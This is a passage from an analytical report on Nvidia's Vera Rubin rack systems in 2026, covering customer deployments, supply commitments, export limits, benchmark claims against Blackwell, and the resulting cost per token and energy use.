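By August, Nvidia had purchase orders from every major cloud company and server maker, according to Kress. The orders show demand for racks, while Nvidia's November release also shows how far some of these companies had progressed.

| Company | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Oracle Cloud Infrastructure | NVL72 racks and Vera CPUs on general sale to cloud customers |
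| Google Cloud | Rented machines based on Vera Rubin, called A5X, on general sale |
| Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave, Nebius | Racks running |
| SpaceX's AI division | Racks due to start soon |
| Meta | Plans to install more Vera Rubin hardware |
| Anthropic | Wider access to Blackwell and Vera Rubin through cloud companies |

Oracle's and Google's offers are the strongest evidence in the list. When a cloud company puts a machine on general sale, it has to accept ordinary paying customers, not only chosen testers, so the hardware has reached paid work, the last of the eight stages. But a new customer may not be able to get one. Kress said every cloud company Nvidia serves was fully using its Nvidia hardware.

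Amazon Web Services is missing from Nvidia's list of running racks, although Nvidia named it in February among the first companies due to offer Vera Rubin. The list is not complete, so Amazon may have some too. Kress announced in August that Amazon would install 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over eight quarters, ending in July 2028. That averages 83,000 a month, more than Buck's minimum for all customers together. Many of these GPUs must be Blackwells or models later than Rubin, since Nvidia could not otherwise supply anyone else.

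OpenAI, which will use the Portsmouth site, has the largest plans that Nvidia has disclosed. Its existing and planned commitments total about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia hardware through 2030. At 4,900 racks per gigawatt, that would be almost 59,000 racks, or nearly five years of output at 1,000 a month. These plans also cover several generations of hardware, so they do not show how many Vera Rubin racks OpenAI will receive.

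The largest cloud companies got their racks sooner than Nvidia had predicted. In August, Kress expected most of the next quarter's growth to come from other buyers, such as neoclouds and enterprises, and growth at the large companies to pick up later. Instead, revenue from the large companies rose 23 percent, from $49 billion to $60 billion, while revenue from the other buyers rose 18 percent, to $47 billion. Kress attributed the other buyers' growth mainly to Vera Rubin deliveries to leading neoclouds and to AI labs that had begun building their own data centers.

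Nvidia doesn't have enough racks for everyone, so it has to choose which customers to supply first. According to 东方财富网, it told analysts that all customers pay the same prices and that it first considers whether a customer has its building ready and its funding in place. Outsiders can't check this, but it would make sense for Nvidia, which gains nothing from a rack in storage. If Nvidia follows this rule, a buyer can move up the queue by finishing its power and cooling early.

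Nvidia also helps some customers pay. By August it had invested nearly $50 billion in AI labs. It also promises some neoclouds a minimum income from part of their capacity so that lenders will finance their buildings, and by November its guarantees totaled $118 billion. Kress acknowledged on the August call that "some will call this circular financing" but argued that the risk was limited because other customers could use the same hardware. She expected labs that rely on Nvidia's finances to account for about a quarter of its business in the following year.

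The shipments are real, but Nvidia's financial support for customers makes its order book weaker evidence of demand, because some buyers could not have ordered as much without it. If one of those buyers failed, Nvidia would lose a customer and might also have to pay on a guarantee.

### What Nvidia has promised its suppliers

Nvidia's purchase commitments, which are orders for parts and factory capacity that it has agreed to pay for, reached $390 billion in the quarter that ended in October. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts its total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. Kress said in August that the largest supply commitments fall in the first three years and that Nvidia needs them for Vera Rubin "today as well as all next year". According to Kerravala, the supply agreements run to the end of the decade.

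Commitments on this scale are good evidence that Nvidia believes its sales forecasts, since it would owe the money even if customers canceled. They are weaker evidence that the racks will arrive, because a supplier with a signed contract can still have trouble making enough parts. In August, Nvidia said customers' forecasts pointed to its revenue doubling in the fiscal year that ends in January 2028, but it predicted growth of only 70 percent because it did not expect enough supply. In November it raised the prediction to 75 percent (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*), partly because of better supply.

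The shortage is clearest in memory. Kress said that memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would rise further in 2027. Nvidia forecast that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, would fall from about 75 percent to between 71 and 72 percent in the quarter after October. Nvidia is also planning more capacity with chip packaging and testing companies, such as Amkor, and with makers of the boards inside chip packages, such as Ibiden and Unimicron. These steps could help raise output above 1,000 racks a month, but new factory capacity rarely has much effect within a few months.

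### China and the US export limits

None of Nvidia's forecasts includes sales of Vera Rubin in China. In both August and November, Nvidia said its outlook assumed no revenue from processors for Chinese data centers. The US had already banned sales of the most advanced Blackwell chips in China by November 2025, according to Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025), and a Rubin GPU is much faster than those chips.

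In January 2026 the US Commerce Department agreed to consider export licenses for some chips case by case. To qualify, a chip had to have less than 6.5 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth and a score below 21,000. The score is the chip's peak dense speed in teraflops multiplied by the number of bits in the format:

H200: 1,979 teraflops × 8 bits = 15,832

Rubin: 17,500 teraflops × 8 bits = 140,000

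The H200, an older Nvidia GPU with 4.8 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, met both conditions. A Rubin GPU has almost seven times the permitted score and three times the permitted bandwidth. A small firmware change, which is enough to adjust a GPU's power setting, could not bring Rubin under these limits.

Kress said that H200s shipped under US licenses to customers based in China made up less than 1 percent of data-center revenue, or under $0.9 billion, in the quarter to July. They also earned Nvidia a lower margin than its other products.

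The rules could still tighten or loosen. 东方财富网 lists new US export controls among the uncertainties facing Nvidia in November, and on the day of its results the company announced a board committee to oversee national security and export controls. But China makes little difference to the count of Vera Rubin racks. The forecast already excludes China, so a tighter rule would not reduce it, and with supply short, Nvidia can sell every rack elsewhere.

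## Measuring speed, energy use and cost per token

A rack's value to its owner depends on how many tokens it generates per megawatt and what each token costs. Nvidia says Vera Rubin improves both about tenfold over Grace Blackwell. Published gains range from less than twofold to thirtyfold, mostly because testers chose different response speeds and baselines.

### What Nvidia claims

Early in 2026, months before anyone published a measurement, Nvidia promised up to ten times the throughput per megawatt for mixture-of-experts models and one-tenth the cost per million tokens. It repeated both figures on 21 July, according to *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026). The energy figure was relative to "Grace Blackwell NVL72", a name that covers both the GB200 rack and the GB300 rack, which has the faster Blackwell Ultra GPUs. The cost figure was relative to the GB200,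 which is the easier of the two to beat.

Peddie, in *Rubin makes inference a rack problem*, links the energy claim to an internal Nvidia test that outsiders cannot repeat because they don't have the model, a mixture-of-experts model with two trillion weights. A test on a public model also supported the July announcement. CoreWeave had run DeepSeek R1 on both generations and found a gain of up to ten times over the GB200.

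In *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), published on 24 August, Nvidia claimed up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300 and up to 35 times lower cost per token. In November, it reported a gain of more than ten times over the GB300 with Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights (NVIDIA, 2026).

| Claimed gain | Model | Prompt length | Speed per user | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
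| Up to 10 times per unit of energy (Peddie) | Internal, 2 trillion weights | Not given | Not given | Blackwell |
| Up to 10 times per megawatt (CoreWeave) | DeepSeek R1 | Not given | Not given | GB200 |
| Up to 30 times per megawatt (Koparkar) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Up to hundreds of thousands of tokens | 160 tokens/s | GB300 |
| More than 10 times per kilowatt (NVIDIA) | Kimi K3 | Median 30,000 tokens, rising to 200,000 in long sessions | At least 50 tokens/s | GB300 |

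### Why the gain depends on response speed

The more users an operator serves at once, the slower each user's reply. The faster each reply has to be, the less data the GPUs can read from memory for each token.

Suppose eight GPUs run Kimi K2, the model from the earlier example, for users with 32,000-token prompts. The weights take 1,040 GB in FP8, and each user's KV cache takes 1.12 GB. Eight Blackwell Ultra GPUs read 64 TB of memory a second, and eight Rubin GPUs read 153.6 TB, or 2.4 times as much. Both groups have the same memory capacity, enough for the weights and the caches of 1,128 users.

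At 50 tokens a second, each step can take at most 20 milliseconds. In that time the Blackwell group can read 1,280 GB. Most of that goes to reading the weights, and the rest is enough for the caches of 222 users. The Rubin group could read 3,072 GB, which is more than its memory holds, so it can serve all 1,128 users.

| Required speed per user | Blackwell Ultra | Rubin | Ratio of total output |
|---|---|---|---|
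| 25 tokens/s | 1,128 users, 31,000 tokens/s | 1,128 users, 75,000 tokens/s | 2.4 |
| 50 tokens/s | 222 users, 11,000 tokens/s | 1,128 users, 75,000 tokens/s | 6.8 |
| 75 tokens/s | 65 users, 4,900 tokens/s | 900 users, 67,500 tokens/s | 14 |
| 100 tokens/s | 40 users, 4,000 tokens/s | 442 users, 44,000 tokens/s | 11 |
| 200 tokens/s | 16 users, 3,200 tokens/s | 54 users, 10,800 tokens/s | 3.4 |

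At 75 tokens a second, the Blackwell group can no longer read all the weights within one step. It can sustain that speed only with so few users that many experts go unused. Rubin reaches the same limit at a higher speed, after which the gap between the two narrows again. A seller can therefore report a large gap by choosing a speed just past Blackwell's limit.

This sketch counts only memory reads and assumes that tokens are routed to experts at random. If more GPUs share the model, each reads less of it, and the largest gap occurs at a higher speed. In real systems, communication between GPUs also limits the top speed. Just below Blackwell's top speed, the ratio can become very large because Blackwell can serve almost no users at that speed. The ratios are per GPU, and a Rubin GPU draws more power, so the gain per megawatt is smaller.

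CoreWeave's chart of its DeepSeek R1 results has the same shape, with a gap that peaks near tenfold in the middle of the speed range, so its "10x" is the best case. The chart's description gives throughput per GPU, while the article's text gives it per megawatt. If the description is right, the gain per megawatt is less than tenfold even at the peak.

### The first tests, in July and August

Two days after Nvidia's July announcement, SemiAnalysis published a lower figure for the same model and baseline. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) report in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* that engineering samples of Vera Rubin running DeepSeek R1 delivered 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of a GB200 rack and 5 times the performance per dollar. They compared Rubin with the GB200's performance in July 2026, and note that the gap is wider against its performance in early 2025.

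The date of the baseline matters because software keeps making old hardware faster. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia doubles down on AI factories* (2026), optimization raised the GB200's throughput per megawatt more than fourfold in three months. If a seller compared new hardware with the GB200 from before those three months, a real 2.5-fold gain would look tenfold. Rubin's software was new in July, so its results should improve too. For a buyer who already owns GB200 racks, the relevant comparison is between Rubin and what those racks can do today.

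The August claim of a 30-fold gain comes from AgentX, a benchmark that SemiAnalysis launched the same day. It replays recorded sessions of the programming agent Claude Code, including the pauses for tool calls. NVIDIA ran the test itself and measured the gain at a speed of 160 tokens a second per user, with SemiAnalysis's review still pending. That speed is high for a model of 1.6 trillion weights, and the GB300 probably served few users at it. The article *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) lists the GB300, the B200 and AMD's MI355 in its subtitle, but not Rubin.

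### MLPerf Inference

MLPerf is a family of benchmarks from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Companies run the tests on their own machines, but they must use the same models, reach a set accuracy and let other participants review their results. Vera Rubin first appeared in MLPerf Inference v6.1, in September 2026, as a preview. The table shows output per GPU, converted from the throughput figures in NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub*.

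| Model | Time limit | Rubin | GB300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | None | 16,435 tokens/s | 9,393 tokens/s | 1.75 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 ms per token | 16,332 tokens/s | 7,042 tokens/s | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15 ms per token | 9,066 tokens/s | 3,612 tokens/s | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-VL (text and images) | None | 33 samples/s | 18 samples/s | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 12 s per answer | 32 answers/s | 17 answers/s | 1.9 |
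| Qwen3-VL | 1.5 s per answer | 18 answers/s | 4.8 answers/s | 3.7 |

Rubin's lead grows as the time limit gets shorter, which matches the sketch. The "up to 3.7x" gain that Nvidia advertises in *MLPerf Benchmarks* comes from the last row. For work without a deadline, such as processing a large archive overnight, the gain is about half as large.

These ratios don't directly measure energy use. Nvidia also reproduces SemiAnalysis figures for the GB300 of 6,000 tokens a second per GPU and 2.8 million per megawatt, which work out to about 2.1 kilowatts per GPU. Nvidia's most optimistic plan for Rubin sites, which uses its MaxLPS software, allows 2.5 kilowatts per GPU. With those power figures, the gains per megawatt range from 1.5 to 3.2 times. They would be even smaller at the rack's full power rating, and with no time limit Rubin might have almost no advantage per megawatt.

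The MLPerf results also show an error in a headline. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Enters The Stage With A Monstrous 10x Uplift*, gives Rubin's output as 800,000 tokens a second "at The Same 150MW". But one Rubin rack generated more than that in two of the three DeepSeek tests, and 150 megawatts can supply several hundred racks. Perhaps 150 was the speed per user, and 800,000 was the output per megawatt.

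### MLPerf Endpoints and MLPerf Training

MLPerf Endpoints, which MLCommons introduced in November, is closer to agent work. It tests long coding sessions and business tasks, and checks whether the model still calls the right tools. Its speed per user includes the wait for the first token, so a system with slow prefill can't hide it. NVIDIA gives the full setup for the Kimi K3 comparison:

| | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
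|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Total output | 41,414 tokens/s | 2,210 tokens/s |
| Average speed per user | 50.4 tokens/s | 56.2 tokens/s |
| Wait for first token, 90th percentile | 4.7 s | 2.3 s |
| Power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |
| Output per kilowatt | 410 tokens/s | 37 tokens/s |

Rubin's gain over the GB300 is 11 times per kilowatt and 28 times per GPU. At this speed, the GB300 handled one request per GPU, while Rubin handled 32. The GB300 has evidently passed the point where its output collapses, so the result is of little use for judging slower services.

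The two runs do not match exactly. The GB300 answered each user 12 percent faster and delivered the first token in half the time, so it might have served a few more users at exactly 50 tokens a second. The power figures, however, probably favor the GB300. Rubin's 100.9 kilowatts is exactly 32/72 of the rack's 227-kilowatt rating, so it is the power allocated to the GPUs, not a measurement. The GB300's 60 kilowatts scales to only 90 kilowatts for a full rack, well below the roughly 150 kilowatts (with overhead) implied by the SemiAnalysis figures. MLCommons has verified the GB300 result, but Rubin's is provisional.

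Dividing power by output gives the energy per token, which was 2.4 joules for Rubin and 27 for the GB300. In the DeepSeek R1 test without a time limit, a Rubin rack running at its full rated power would use 0.19 joules per token. Energy per token on the same hardware can vary more than tenfold depending on the model and the speed, so a figure means little without both.

The gains are more modest in training. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that Vera Rubin achieved up to twice the GB300's performance per GPU in MLPerf Training v6.1. This is close to the 2.3-fold difference in peak NVFP4 speed. Nvidia had promised up to four times the training performance of Blackwell. The GB300 trained up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 in the previous round, so Rubin may train close to three times as fast as the GB200. Training also scaled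 well across the new racks. Going from 256 to 1,024 GPUs cut the training time for DeepSeek-V3 from 16 minutes to about four.

No one independent of the companies that sell or rent the racks has yet published detailed results from a production rack. Nvidia ran the AgentX test and the Endpoints comparison, CoreWeave rents out the racks, and Ibarra and colleagues' figures come from engineering samples. Koparkar says that Rubin also leads in two independent benchmarks, AgentX and Artificial Analysis's AgentPerf, but gives no numbers. The MLPerf Inference results deserve the most weight for now because they follow common rules and cover several response speeds.

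### Hadidi's model of memory bandwidth and split decode

In Hadidi's simulations, published in November 2026, decode gained far more from faster memory than from faster arithmetic. This helps explain why the measured gains are closer to the increase in bandwidth than to Nvidia's headline speeds. Epoch AI's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) similarly compares chips by memory and the links between chips as well as by arithmetic.

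Faster arithmetic can still raise a site's total output, because prefill depends on it. In Hadidi's deployments, prefill used 38 to 85 percent of the power when the GPUs had to process every prompt from scratch. Agents resend mostly the same context at every step, and in the sessions Quilici and colleagues recorded, more than 95 percent of it was already in the KV cache. Prefill should therefore use a smaller share of the power for agents, and memory bandwidth should matter more.

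Hadidi mainly examined whether it is worthwhile to split decode between two groups of chips, as Nvidia does with Rubin GPUs and the Groq 3 LPX. In the simulations, each design could use up to 128 kilowatts and had to produce a token at least every 50 milliseconds. The split design's output per kilowatt ranged from 10 percent below ordinary decode's to 8 percent above. Hadidi treats differences of up to 9 percent as within the model's error, and none of the split design's leads persisted when the assumed chip specifications changed. The largest lead arose only because the split design happened to leave enough power for eleven prefill units instead of ten.

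Nvidia argues for the split as a way to deliver much faster replies. In March it said that adding LPX racks to Vera Rubin would raise throughput per megawatt 35-fold, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The white-paper text in GamesBeat's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin opens Agentic AI frontier* describes an "ultra-premium" service for models with trillions of weights and contexts of a million tokens. GPUs will probably fall behind at such speeds because of memory latency. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* notes that this latency has not improved at all, while GPU memory bandwidth grows two- to threefold each generation. At 1,000 tokens a second, a token has to pass through dozens of layers in one millisecond, so small fixed delays add up.

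Hadidi's main comparison barely covers this case, because its limit of 50 milliseconds per token means 20 tokens a second, a fiftieth of the speed for which Nvidia sells the LPX. Chips like the LPX also exceeded the power budget. Each tray holds 4 GB and draws an estimated 3 kilowatts, so even a model of 737 billion weights would need trays drawing more than 500 kilowatts in total. With a stricter limit of 10 milliseconds, the split design led by 17 percent for one type of model, but the lead fell to 4 percent when the number of GPUs used for ordinary decode could vary more freely.

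Evidence from real systems gives the split some support. ByteDance reports using it on nearly 10,000 GPUs, and tests of a system called FastAFD showed 35 to 45 percent more decode output per GPU. Hadidi replies that the gain disappears in the model when both designs use their best layouts for the same number of GPUs. This is a fair objection to FastAFD's baseline, but it rests on a model rather than a measurement. When Hadidi tested the model against 252 published throughput results, it greatly overestimated the output of single systems. It is better at comparing two designs, but nobody has published measurements of decode split between two kinds of chip, which would be needed to test the model on the Rubin and LPX pairing.

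Software may also close part of the gap. SemiAnalysis reports that the program TileRT reached up to 500 tokens a second per user on one Blackwell server, about three times the speed of a GB300 rack with ordinary software. A buyer who needs 20 to 100 tokens a second has little reason to add LPX racks. If a buyer wants 1,000 tokens a second, it makes sense to ask Nvidia for a result measured on their own model.

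### What a token costs

The cost of a token is the hourly cost of the hardware divided by the tokens it generates in an hour. For the GB300, NVIDIA gives $2.65 per GPU-hour and 6,000 tokens a second, at 116 tokens a second per user:

$2.65 ÷ (6,000 × 3,600) × 1 million = $0.12 per million tokens

A new rack lowers this cost only if output rises faster than the price. At Kress's figures of $40 billion per gigawatt for Vera Rubin and $25 billion for Blackwell, a customer pays 1.6 times as much to fill the same power supply. If output per gigawatt rises tenfold, spending on Nvidia hardware per token falls by a factor of:

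10 ÷ 1.6 = 6.25

If output rises only threefold, the factor is 1.9.

The owner also needs a building and electricity, which cost about the same per gigawatt for either generation. If the hardware lasts five years and the building, with its cooling and grid connection, costs $15 billion and lasts 15 years, a third of the building's cost, or $5 billion, counts toward the hardware's lifetime. Electricity for a gigawatt running day and night for those five years costs about $3 billion at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

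| Cost of one gigawatt over five years | Blackwell | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia hardware | $25 billion | $40 billion |
| Share of the building | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Electricity | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Total | $33 billion | $48 billion |

The total rises by 45 percent. The cost per token falls to about a seventh with ten times the output, and by half with three times the output. With 1.5 times the output, the estimate above for DeepSeek R1 without a time limit, the buyer saves almost nothing. Spreading the building and electricity costs over more tokens helps Rubin somewhat, but the assumptions about those costs matter little because Nvidia's hardware makes up most of the total.

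At these prices, Nvidia's two July claims are inconsistent. A tenfold increase in output would cut the cost per token to about one-seventh, and cutting it to one-tenth would require 14 or 15 times the output. The August figures are even less consistent, because 30 times the output at one thirty-fifth of the cost would mean that a megawatt of Rubin costs less than a megawatt of GB300. Nvidia may have taken each maximum at a different response speed, or used other prices.

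Kress's figures may also overstate Rubin's cost to an ordinary buyer, because the $40 billion includes LPX racks. Ibarra and colleagues' gains of 5.4 times per megawatt and 5 times per dollar imply that a megawatt of Rubin costs only about 8 percent more to own than a megawatt of GB200. At that cost, a threefold gain in output would cut the cost per token by almost two-thirds. Nvidia's price increases in 2027 will reduce the saving.

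Electricity is less than a tenth of the cost in this example, yet Nvidia advertises tokens per megawatt more than anything else. That measure is useful for operators whose sites have no spare power, but tokens per dollar is a better first measure for others.

### Why total energy use can still rise

Total energy use is the number of tokens multiplied by the energy per token. If the energy per token falls to a tenth, total energy use falls only if people generate less than ten times as many tokens. Agents make that unlikely. According to data Koparkar cites from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, agent tasks use 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. A user who switches from chatting on the old hardware to running agents on the new would then use 1.5 times as much energy per request, even with the full tenfold gain in efficiency.

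Lower prices also make new uses worthwhile. A company that could not afford to have an agent check every change to its software may do so when the price falls by half. CoreWeave points out that customers can run far more traffic on the same power or the same traffic on far less. Its examples are all customers that want to run more traffic, including a security company that wants to protect more devices and a search company that wants to serve more users.

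For now, supply of hardware and power limits energy use more than demand for tokens does. Cloud companies still have customers for their older chips, so they have little reason to switch them off when Vera Rubin arrives. The new racks therefore add to the world's electricity use, no matter how little energy they use per token.
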